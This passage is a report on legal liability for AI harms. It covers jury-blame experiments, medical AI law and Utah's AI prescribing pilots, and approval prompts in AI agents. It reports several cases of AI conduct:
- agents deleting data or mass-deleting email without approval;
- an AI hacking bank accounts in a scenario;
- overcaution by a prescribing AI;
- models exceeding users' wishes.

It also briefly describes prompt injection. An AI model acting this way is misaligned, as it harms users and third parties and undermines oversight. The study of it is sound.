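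In the bail experiment, a judge with the same authority received the same advice from either a human expert or an AI. People split the fault about evenly when the advice came from the human expert, but put more of it on the judge when it came from the AI. This comparison separates the effect of a machine from the effect of receiving a decision from someone else. Avery didn't run a human-to-human version of the car crashes, so it is unclear whether people would also split the fault evenly between two drivers.

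Avery doubts that ordinary people want to protect the technology, as Elish's account might suggest they do. He proposes that people look for someone capable of acting morally. Participants rated the judge's moral capacity for the task at 63 out of 100, the human expert's at 50 and the AI's at 18, and they tended to put more fault on whoever they rated higher. These results fit his explanation but don't prove it, because an AI also differs from a human expert in other ways, such as being unable to pay or go to prison.

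In the last version, participants also read that research shows handovers set the recipient up for failure. The average rose to 49.4, almost an even split. Avery calls this only a possible partial correction. Opinions also varied more, and he suggests that some people may have blamed the judge more after learning that the danger was well known. A plaintiff's expert witness could give jurors the same information, though the developer would probably bring an expert to dispute it.

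### Drivers whose attention had wandered

On Avery's scale, participants had to choose between the driver and the other side. In another online experiment, 250 licensed drivers instead rated the driver, the car and its manufacturer separately. In every version, a partly automated car had driven well for a long time, then suddenly needed the driver to take over, and crashed when the driver didn't. Some participants read that the driver had been paying attention, and others that the driver had been using the entertainment system or daydreaming, for either seconds or minutes.

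Participants put most of the responsibility on the driver in every version. They blamed distracted drivers about ten points more than attentive ones, even though they understood that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to prevent the crash. The distraction didn't lead them to shift any responsibility from the driver to the manufacturer.

Participants blamed drivers whose minds drifted after a long stretch with nothing to do about as much as drivers who chose to play with a touchscreen. That blame is reasonable for the touchscreen users but less so for the others, since almost everyone's mind drifts in those conditions. Many participants explained that the driver had agreed to supervise the car, and some pointed to the manual. About 80% of participants had never or rarely driven such a car, so they may not have known how hard it is to keep watching one.

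### Where the AI's share of the fault goes

A jury that blames the AI has to assign that share of the fault elsewhere, and Nguyen and colleagues traced where it goes in a mock-juror experiment. The 199 participants each judged two of four invented cases, which produced 398 records. Every case involved a $100,000 loss and a company that had both developed and deployed the AI.

| Case | What happened | Records that blamed the AI |
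|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan cloned an influencer's voice, and a scammer used a recording to trick her husband | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition followed an AI's diet plan and a friend's advice to fast | 9.5% |
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded a friend's novel to an AI, which later reproduced parts of it for strangers | 39.6% |
| Data loss | An agent told to fix a restaurant's website deleted a neighbouring business's records without asking | 37.1% |

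In the first phase, participants considered who had caused the harm and who could or should have prevented it, then divided the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI. In the second, they learned that an AI is not a legal person and divided the fault again among the other three. In the third, they learned how the law turns percentages of fault into money and divided the fault once more, while an on-screen calculator showed what each party would pay or receive.

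Of the 190 people who passed the attention checks for both cases, 69 (36%) blamed the AI in at least one. One of the 69 gave the agent 65% of the fault in the data-loss case because it "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", but saw no reason to blame the company separately. That view would be a problem for a plaintiff's lawyer, since only the company could have made the agent check.

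The estimate of how much blame "leaked" to people depends on where the AI's share should have gone, as one participant's answers about the leaked manuscript show.

| | Author (victim) | Company | Editor (user) | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| If the company takes the AI's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| If all three take it in proportion | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% | – |
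| Actual second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

On the first measure, the company should take all 15 of the AI's points because it built the AI. The participant instead gave the author 15 extra points and the editor 10, so 25 points leaked. This is more than the AI's original share because the participant also cut the company's share by 10.

The second measure treats the AI like a defendant who has left the case and scales up everyone else's share by dividing each of the first answers by 0.85. The third row of the table shows the results. The author's share is now 13.2 points too high and the editor's is 3.8 points too high, so about 17 points leaked.

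Another participant gave the same first answer but then chose 12%, 47% and 41%. Eight points leaked on the first measure but none on the second, because those percentages are the proportional shares after rounding.

The overall estimates are so far apart because some people merely rescaled their answers. Blame shifted in 71 of 97 records (73%) on the first measure and in 26 of 95 (27%) on the second, which can't include the two records that gave the AI all the fault. On the first measure, the blame shifted to the user alone in 31 records, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17.

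The first measure fits better if the law treats the AI as the company's product or as something like its employee. The second is better evidence of a tendency to blame people in particular, because it doesn't count anyone who kept the parties' relative shares the same. Both percentages leave out the records that never blamed the AI. Across all 389 usable records, blame leaked in about 18% on the first measure and 7% on the second, so leakage is a risk for victims but not the usual result.

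It can still cost the author a lot of money when it happens. Suppose the editor has no money and several liability applies. The author would collect $55,000 if the company were held responsible for the AI's whole share of the fault, but only $30,000 under the participant's actual answer.

Some of the change in participants' answers may have had nothing to do with the AI. Every participant learned that the AI couldn't bear fault, so there was no comparison group to show how much people change their answers just from reconsidering a case.

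### Jurors rarely rescue a losing claim

Jurors who know about a state's fault threshold might adjust the percentages of fault so that the victim still gets paid. In the third phase, Nguyen and colleagues taught two-thirds of participants one rule with a threshold and taught the others only rules that change payments gradually.

Few people crossed a threshold. It happened in 10 of the 258 records from people who had learned a threshold rule (3.9%), nine times in the victim's favour, and in 3 of the other 131 records (2.3%). After adjusting for people's earlier answers, the researchers estimated that learning a threshold rule raised the chance of a result favouring the victim by 3.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from almost zero to 7.6.

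One person in the data-loss case cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49% without giving a new reason. Under the rule that person had learned, the change raised the victim's compensation from nothing to $51,000. Others made new arguments or assumed new facts, and nobody who explained a change mentioned the money.

Most jurors therefore probably wouldn't reduce the user's share of fault to save the claim in the Nevada example, where the user's approval pushed that share above half and cost them $55,000. But many participants had little opportunity to show that they would. Under contributory negligence, for instance, only 14 of 58 records started in the range where the researchers thought a change was likely.

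The effect may be stronger in real verdicts. Best and Donohue (2012), cited by Nguyen and colleagues, found that juries were less likely to put more than half the fault on victims in states where doing so would bar the claim. States differ in other ways too, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

### When people blame the machine more

People sometimes blame the machine more than its user. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) described a user who told an AI to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. The 50 participants' average blame ratings were 78 out of 100 for the AI and 45 for the user. In a second experiment, one group read that the user had told the AI to hack the accounts, and they gave the user 87 and the AI 47.

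The difference came from who had chosen the harmful method, not who acted last, since the AI carried out the hacking in both versions. A user who approves an agent's plan falls somewhere in between, because they agreed to the method but didn't come up with it. If the prompt was "Transfer money from these accounts?", jurors would probably treat a yes much like an instruction. If it was only "Continue?", they might leave most of the blame with the AI. None of these experiments compared a user who had approved an action with one who was never asked, so how much approval reduces the AI's share of the blame is still a guess.

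Carro and Lagnado also tried adding the developer to the story. Participants judged the developer to be an important cause and saw the user as less of a cause, but they did not reduce the AI's causal role. Avery found no such reduction for drivers when he named the developers, perhaps because he presented them as an alternative to the AI rather than as an additional party. A plaintiff's lawyer would benefit from describing the developer's decisions separately from what the AI did.

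Research on cars also has mixed results. As Nguyen and colleagues summarise it, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones across the situations tested. Awad and colleagues (2020) found that people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both it and the human made mistakes. The second study is closer to a handover, because both a person and a machine could have prevented the crash.

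Hans (2000), whose work Nguyen and colleagues also cite, found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals, and not simply because corporations had more money. But the same jurors were more suspicious of injured individuals, so a user who sues over an action they approved may face a sceptical jury even if the jurors dislike the company. Nguyen and colleagues also describe a study by Lima and colleagues (2023), which found that people held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines but expected developers to pay more. Jurors who blame the user may therefore still want the developer to pay.

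### What a trial adds

Avery told participants that there were no right answers and asked them to "go with your gut instinct", whereas a judge tells jurors to follow the law and the evidence. Nguyen and colleagues came closer to a judge's instructions by teaching participants three legal tests of fault and checking that they understood them. But they recruited only people with at least a bachelor's degree, who may reason differently from an ordinary jury.

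The scenarios also treated as settled some facts that the parties would dispute at trial. In the data-loss case, participants read that the company could easily have built a feature that asked before deleting files. At trial, the developer might call an engineer to testify that users stop reading such prompts if they see too many. The plaintiff might reply with the company's own records, like those of the Autopilot lockouts in the Tesla case. A short scenario would include such records only if a researcher thought to add them.

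The participants didn't discuss the cases with one another either. Avery notes that research on group discussion is inconsistent, but that groups often end up with a more extreme version of the view most members started with. Deliberation could therefore increase the blame on users, though a single juror who knows how hard it is to supervise a machine could reduce it.

These experiments also leave out punitive damages, which made up most of the Tesla judgment. A user's approval may do little to prevent such damages.

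### Users who blame themselves

Most disputes never reach a jury. Lawyers base settlement offers on what they expect jurors to do, so a widespread belief that jurors blame users would lower those offers even if that belief were wrong.

Elish points out that users who think an accident was their own fault may not use their legal rights. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested what makes people feel responsible by having 274 participants supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI left each person with six, four, two or one available actions, and in the last emergency the drone crashed whichever action they chose. People with only one action felt less responsible than the others, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. The number of available actions did not affect how responsible participants thought the developer was.

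Participants could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. An approval request that offers only "yes" or "no" therefore resembles the version with one action, and may leave users feeling that the decision wasn't really theirs. Offering a second option might change that even if neither option could prevent the harm. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices". Feeling responsible for a simulated crash is different from deciding not to sue over a real loss, but a developer could find that a second option reduces complaints without preventing accidents.

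## Medical AI that must leave the decision to a clinician

A doctor should be a much better check on an AI than a distracted driver. Doctors have years of training, can examine the patient and often have more than a few seconds to decide. American medical law relies on their judgement and rewards companies whose products advise clinicians but leave the decision to the clinician.

### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

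Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug or medical device can satisfy its duty to warn by warning the doctor, even if the patient never hears about the risk. Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025) gives the usual reasons: doctors have the knowledge to weigh the risks, deal with patients directly and are best placed to tailor advice to each one. In a 2003 Alabama case quoted in Reed Smith's *One headcount to learned intermediary rule them all*, a device maker had a duty to warn only the physicians and perfusionists (who run the heart-lung machine) using the device, not the patient.

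Suppose an AI tool recommends doses of a blood thinner, and its developer has told hospitals that the tool is unreliable for people with kidney disease. A doctor follows the tool's advice for a patient with kidney disease, and she bleeds badly. The developer has a strong defence against the claim that it should have warned the patient, and her best remaining claim may be against the doctor. A warning about lithium batteries protected the ferry developer in a similar way, but a doctor has a professional duty to read the warning and act on it.

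The doctrine covers only warnings, so the patient could still argue that the tool should have refused to calculate doses for people with kidney disease. It also protects the developer only if the doctor was adequately warned. A maker could often win by showing that the doctor would have prescribed the product anyway. Winston & Strawn's *Product Liability & Mass Torts Digest* reports that, since a 2024 ruling by California's Supreme Court, patients there can also try to prove that a poor warning caused their injury by arguing that the doctor would have told them about a stronger warning and that a sensible patient would then have refused the treatment.

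A bigger problem for AI is that the defence depends on a doctor making the decision. Crowell & Moring's *Shifting Liability* warns companies that they could lose this defence if their AI bypasses the doctor, for example by identifying normal scans that no doctor then reviews. If a tool cleared 60% of a hospital's chest X-rays by itself, it would save radiologists a lot of time, but its maker could hardly claim to have relied on their judgement about those X-rays. The maker therefore has a legal reason to have the tool send every X-ray to a radiologist, even those where the radiologist adds nothing.

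### Software that a clinician can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016 Congress exempted software that supports clinicians' decisions if it meets four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets. The examples below are from *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026).

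| Condition | Software that meets it | Software that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals | Suggests an antibiotic from symptoms and recent hospital stays | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| 2. It uses accepted medical information | Drafts a report from a radiologist's own findings | Does so using information from unverified sources |
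| 3. It supports a clinician's decision | Lists treatment options in order of priority | Raises an alarm for sepsis |
| 4. The clinician can independently review the basis of its advice | Estimates the risk of death within 90 days of a lung transplant, for planning | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |

The fourth condition determines how much the software must leave to the clinician. The developer must intend the software to let clinicians review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the algorithm. It also recommends that the software show the relevant facts about the patient and note what is unknown, without overwhelming the clinician with detail.

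Software is more likely to be regulated if it informs urgent decisions, because people over-rely on automated suggestions when they have no time to consider anything else. A tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble can escape regulation, but Faruq and Deoras say that the same tool can't if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. This approach is more realistic than treating a driver with one second's notice as a safeguard.

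The condition is weak because it concerns what the developer intends. Faruq and Deoras's list of what a developer should provide does not include evidence that clinicians catch the tool's mistakes. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations help them do so. The 457 clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. A deliberately biased AI cut their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the AI also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had used, which should have exposed the bias, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two falls was too small to distinguish from chance. The result is a poor sign for a rule that depends on clinicians checking the AI's reasoning, although an AI that reads X-rays would fail the first condition anyway, and a written explanation might work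 better than a highlighted picture.

The FDA last revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. Software that gives one specific answer still fails the third condition, but the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency also stopped treating urgency as part of the third condition, though it still matters under the fourth. Covington judges in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) that the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call it unusual that the FDA made these changes without asking for public comment.

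The first change removes an incentive for developers to offer doctors worse options. Previously, if a developer's software found only one suitable antibiotic, the developer had a reason to add two worse ones so that the doctor formally had a choice. Those extra options would have resembled the "pseudo-choices" in the drone experiment.

Developers also have an incentive to replace alarms with less urgent notices. A sepsis alarm is a regulated device, so a developer could avoid regulation by instead putting the same patient on a list of possible concerns for doctors to read on their rounds. The doctor would have longer to think, but the patient might go untreated for hours.

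### Premarket approval and *Riegel v. Medtronic*

Federal law also protects some makers of the products the FDA has examined most thoroughly from some lawsuits, whether or not those products leave anything to a doctor. In 1996 a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during a heart procedure, after his doctor inflated it beyond the maximum pressure on the label. Riegel and his wife sued the maker, Medtronic, under New York law, but in 2008 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that federal law barred their main claims.

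A 1976 law forbids states to impose device safety requirements that differ from federal ones or add to them. The Court reasoned that premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, sets federal requirements for the particular device, because the maker then needs permission for any change to the design or label that affects safety. In the Court's view, a jury that found the approved design unsafe would in effect impose a different requirement, so federal law overrides the state claim, which is known as preemption.

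Patients can still sue a maker that broke FDA requirements. Preemption also gives little protection to makers of devices that the FDA cleared because they resemble something already on the market, which is how most medical AI reaches the market. The Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each premarket approval and 20 hours on each of these clearances.

| Route to market | FDA review | Claims under state law |
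|---|---|---|
| Exempt decision support | None | Available |
| Clearance as similar to an existing device | Limited | Mostly available |
| Premarket approval | Extensive | Many barred |

Exempt software must leave the decision to a clinician, and its developer has no preemption defence if a patient sues. A developer with premarket approval could let its AI act alone and still defeat many claims about its design and warnings. A company therefore gains this protection by persuading the FDA that its product is safe, whether or not a doctor checks each result. Premarket approval is slow and expensive, however, and suits a catheter better than a model that the developer wants to update every few months.

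Preemption can also leave patients without compensation. Suppose a patient loses $1 million and a jury would put 60% of the fault on the maker and 40% on the doctor. If preemption protects the maker and the doctor owes only her own share, the patient collects $400,000. If the AI acted alone, the patient may have nobody else to sue.

Some developers have accepted responsibility without that protection. *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era* (Duffourc and Gerke, 2024) mentions autonomous systems that diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The FDA authorised the first of these, IDx-DR, in 2018 through a less demanding route than premarket approval. Its maker carried malpractice insurance and said it would take responsibility for the system's errors. The company's business, like Waymo's, depended on removing the human decision-maker.

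### Clinicians as "liability sinks"

*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton et al., 2024) argues that the usual arrangement is unfair to clinicians. The clinician can't see in any useful detail how the AI reached its recommendation, and their role shrinks to a quick check. The law still treats the decision as theirs, so they absorb the liability. This is the legal counterpart of Elish's moral crumple zone.

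The paper favors arrangements that leave clinicians more room to work out with patients what the patients want. For example, an AI that listed a patient's likely outcomes under each treatment would give the clinician useful information and leave them more of the decision than one that recommended surgery.

The argument is stronger about control than about money, because insurers usually pay the damages for American doctors, and British hospitals generally pay for their staff through a shared state scheme. Doctors can also overrule an AI, and outside emergencies they usually have time to do so. But a developer saves just as much when a hospital or an insurer pays in its place, and a proposed US federal safe harbour for AI used by professionals would increase the saving.

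### How jurors judge a doctor who overrules an AI

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist accused of missing a brain bleed or lung cancer. Some participants read that no AI had been involved, some that an AI had also missed the problem, and some that an AI had found it but the radiologist had disagreed.

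| What the radiologist missed | Sided with the patient: no AI | AI missed it too | AI found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 56.3% | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 65.2% | 63.5% | 78.7% |

The radiologist lost about 14 to 17 percentage points of support by overruling an AI that turned out to be right. When the AI agreed with the radiologist, support rose by 2 to 6 points, which could easily be chance. Participants were more forgiving if they also learned how often the AI raised false alarms, most clearly in the brain bleed case.

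*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an earlier experiment in which 2,000 American adults read about a doctor whose treatment harmed a patient. If the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. If it had recommended unusual care, participants were not similarly lenient toward a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care.

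A doctor who believes these results has a reason to order another scan or a biopsy every time an AI gives a warning. This would be defensive medicine, and a developer could encourage it without meaning to. Suppose 10 of 1,000 scans show cancer. At one setting, the AI finds nine of the cancers and also flags 40 healthy scans. At a more sensitive setting, it finds all ten but flags 240 healthy scans. The second setting saves the developer from explaining a missed cancer, but it gives the radiologist 200 more false alarms to dismiss. Dismissing a warning also leaves a record that a patient's lawyer could use if the warning was correct.

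The two experiments show that an AI can add to a doctor's legal risk. They can't show that doctors absorb the developer's share of the fault, which the term "liability sink" implies, because neither had participants divide fault between the doctor and the developer.

### When the doctor's review makes the answer worse

Leaving the final decision to a doctor helps patients only if the doctor improves on the AI's answer. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% for the AI and 47% for physicians, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical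 Superintelligence* (2026).

The study compared the AI with doctors rather than with doctors reviewing the AI. Whether a review would help depends on how often the doctor rejects right answers and how often they correct wrong ones. If the AI is right with probability *A*, and the doctor rejects a share *r* of its right answers and corrects a share *q* of its wrong ones, then

accuracy after review = *A*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *A*)*q*.

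This is higher than *A* only when (1 − *A*)*q* is greater than *Ar*, or

*q*/*r* > *A*/(1 − *A*).

When the AI is right 83% of the time, the doctor must be almost five times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to reject a right one, or accuracy will fall. A doctor who rejects one right answer in ten loses 8.3 correct diagnoses per hundred cases, and would have to correct about half of the AI's 17 mistakes to make up for it. That seems a lot to expect of someone who gets 36% of these cases right when working alone. At *A* = 50%, the doctor would improve accuracy just by being more likely to correct a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

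Doctors sometimes fail to use good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), half of 50 physicians had access to GPT-4. They scored 76% on difficult cases, compared with 74% for the other physicians and 92% for GPT-4 alone. Some of the gap between GPT-4 alone and the physicians with access to it may come from doctors asking the model poor questions rather than rejecting its answers.

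Clinicians can also accept bad advice from AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms alongside what they believed was an AI's suggestion. Very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Training may not solve this. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Doctors who saw sound advice were 84.9% accurate, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases.

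As a rough illustration, if a reviewer with the experienced radiologists' rates worked with an AI that was right 83% of the time, the two together would be right 76% of the time. The radiologists' rates and the AI's 83% come from very different tasks, so the 76% is not a forecast.

There are good reasons not to remove the doctor yet. Microsoft's cases were simulated, and a hospital would send its hardest real ones to a specialist. Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do, so a doctor who rejects some right answers may still be worth having if the few mistakes they catch would have led to needless surgery. But the learned intermediary doctrine and the FDA's exemption reward the developer for leaving the decision to a clinician even where *q* is low and *r* is high. Both rules may become harder to defend as AI improves, because a higher *A* raises the standard the reviewer has to meet.

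### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing medical AI with less review by doctors. Its Office of AI Policy can waive state rules for a company for up to a year at a time. Doctronic, the first company to use such a waiver for prescriptions, has an AI that renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

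The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out three phases of doctor review. For the first 250 patients, a doctor approves each prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, and for the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each one afterwards. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. In every phase, the AI must pass complicated cases to a doctor, and a patient or pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any time.

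The 250-patient test was fairly weak. Even if an AI made no serious mistakes in 250 cases, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%. Blood pressure renewals also reveal little about how well the AI handles blood thinners, which were on the list too. The state has since changed the rule to require 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

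In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board recommended suspending the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) rejected the recommendation because a doctor was still approving every renewal, which would no longer be true in the third phase.

Early results suggest that the AI defers too much. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the board, describes the system as "generally showing overcaution, which is good". Overcaution does little harm while a doctor is reviewing everything. Once that is no longer the case, it could delay medicine for people who have trouble seeing a doctor. Doctronic's proposal says that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least some areas. *Healthcare AI* also reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with one another, but this is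 less reassuring if the reviewing doctors saw the AI's decision before making their own.

Nolla Health's pilot goes further, because its AI issues new prescriptions for mild acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports prices from $4.99 a month. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, two doctors must independently approve every prescription at first. Doctors can switch to weekly reviews of prescriptions already issued only if they have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time and it has never missed a case that it should have stopped. In the last stage, doctors check at least 10% of prescriptions each month. If each doctor took two minutes and cost $150 an hour, review in the first stage would cost $10 per prescription, about twice the lowest monthly price. Nolla therefore has a strong financial reason to reach the second stage, and the state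 is right to make that move depend on results rather than time.

The pilots do not protect the companies from lawsuits. The Utah Office of AI Policy says that patients keep all their usual legal remedies, and that each company must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure itself. Doctronic has a policy that explicitly covers its AI, according to Medical Economics (2026). It also agreed to cover the state's losses from claims over the pilot. Nolla's contract, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids user terms that limit the company's liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs.

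Every prescription also carries a licensed doctor's name, which looks like the arrangement that Lawton and colleagues criticise. By the third phase, Doctronic's named doctor may never have seen 90% or more of the renewals. The state has agreed not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber and relying on the AI, if they have no direct contact with the patient. This agreement doesn't stop a patient from suing the doctor, and it is hard to reconcile with the Utah Office of AI Policy's statement that the licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched".

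Doctronic would gain less than usual from blaming that doctor. It built the AI, runs the service, and employs or contracts with the doctors, and employers generally have to pay for their employees' negligence. It would also struggle to argue that a doctor who never dealt with the patient was a learned intermediary. But Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that it is unclear whether the company will bear the responsibility that a signing doctor normally bears. She says courts haven't settled the question, mostly because nobody has brought it to them.

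Until they do, the insurance requirement may protect patients more than having a doctor's name on the prescription. An insurer has a reason to ask how many mistakes the doctors' reviews catch before it agrees to cover the system with fewer reviews. A start-up that insures itself has no outside insurer to ask this, and if it runs out of money, an injured patient may have only the named doctor left to sue.

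## Approval prompts and terms of use in AI agents

The doctors in Utah's pilots are trained and paid to check an AI's decisions. With an ordinary AI agent, the person who assigned the task usually does the checking, by clicking a button in a prompt. The developer decides when that prompt appears, or lets the deployer decide. The developer also writes the terms of use, which largely determine who pays if the agent buys the wrong thing.

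### What agents ask about

Most consumer agents ask before they spend money or contact other people. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent asked before making a purchase or sending an email, and OpenAI trained it to refuse bank transfers, according to AARP. Its predecessor, Operator, had spent $31 of a newspaper columnist's money on a dozen eggs. OpenAI has since replaced ChatGPT agent with ChatGPT Work, which asks before bookings or payments, according to the software vendor Spur.

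Anthropic and Google set similar approval rules for their browser agents. Coding agents ask for approval of more technical steps. According to Yao, Claude Code may need approval to edit files or run commands, while OpenAI's Codex combines approvals with a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can do little damage.

| Agent | Asks before | Usually needn't ask before |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent (retired) | Buying, sending email | Browsing and research |
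| Claude in Chrome, at its August 2025 launch | Buying, publishing, sharing personal data | Ordinary clicks on sites the user has approved |
| Google's auto browse in Chrome, at its January 2026 launch | Buying, posting on social media | Comparing prices, filling in forms |
| Claude Code, by default | Editing files, running most commands | Reading files, running commands the user has already allowed |

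The refusals are harder to explain than the prompts, because a user can check the amount of a bank transfer as easily as the price of a hotel room. The likely reason for refusing the transfer but only asking about the booking is that bank transfers are much harder to reverse than card payments, which is also why fraudsters like them. Anthropic also blocked Claude from financial websites at launch. Both decisions make sense as safety measures, but they also remove the tasks most likely to end in an expensive complaint.

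Companies give safety and security as their reasons for confirmations and refusals. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* presents them as ways to prevent "harmful or unintended outcomes". It also warns of prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or email hijack the agent. That is a good reason for an agent to ask before sending an email, which could easily leak someone's files. The companies don't mention lawsuits, but they would have little reason to.

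On some sensitive sites, ChatGPT agent also had a "watch mode" that required the user to supervise it. This gave the user roughly the job of the driver of a Level 2 car, though a user who looks away from a website is in much less danger.

Businesses that use a model, rather than the company that trained it, sometimes choose when it asks for approval. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a general policy for high-risk actions and a second confirmation policy that businesses building on the model can change. According to Collab365's *GPT-6 Astra turns computer use into an admin decision*, companies using OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, can control which websites and apps the agent may use and when a person must confirm a consequential action. An employer probably knows better than OpenAI which of its systems are delicate. The setting would also help OpenAI in court, because an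 employer that had switched confirmations off would struggle to complain that the agent hadn't asked for approval.

### Whether the agent really does ask

An approval policy helps only if the agent follows it. OpenAI tests this for agents that operate a computer, and the GPT-5.6 family scores high.

| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages | General confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
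| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The differences between models are too small to mean much. If the scores are shares of test cases handled correctly, Sol got about one financial case in fifty wrong, an error rate that would affect many purchases if an agent had millions of users. But OpenAI doesn't separate purchases made without asking from other mistakes, and the test cases may not resemble ordinary shopping. The same system card reports that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users wanted in coding tasks, though it rarely did so. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions or lose data.

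OpenAI delivers its confirmation policy through the system message, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. The model is trained to follow these instructions but can still fail to. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) inspected twelve open-source projects for building personal agents and companions and found that whether a limit holds depends on whether code or a prompt enforces it. They read the projects' code without running it, so they can't say how often the prompt-based limits fail.

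Summer Yue, an AI researcher at Meta, asked an agent to help organise her email, and it began deleting messages by the thousand, according to *AI agents* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. Yue said that she had told the agent not to act without her approval, and that it lost this instruction when it condensed a long history to save space. An email service that required a new click from the account holder before deleting more than fifty messages would have stopped the agent even after it lost the instruction.

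Users don't always answer an agent's questions. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* lists checkout as a point where the agent needed the user's input, but notes that in some other cases the agent could ask for feedback, get none and carry on. Carrying on is sensible when the question is about the layout of a report. If the user can't undo the action, the agent should wait, because the user may not have seen the question.

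### Whether anyone reads the prompt

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of its permission prompts. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users approve prompts without checking them. If 20 of 1,000 proposed commands are mistakes, a user who rejects exactly those 20 and a user who rejects 20 at random both approve 98% of the prompts, but the second user catches less than one mistake on average.

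The useful number is the share of bad actions that users stop (*d* in the hose model), but companies rarely publish it. Experiments by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues suggest that it is low for ordinary prompts. In the Hossain experiment, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests they saw.

As people get used to an agent, many stop approving individual steps. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that new Claude Code users let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong instead of checking each step. People who keep using a tool may differ from those who give up on it, so experience may not be the whole explanation. Watching and stepping in may well be a better use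 of attention for code that the user can restore from a backup, but it doesn't work for an email, which is sent before anyone can interrupt.

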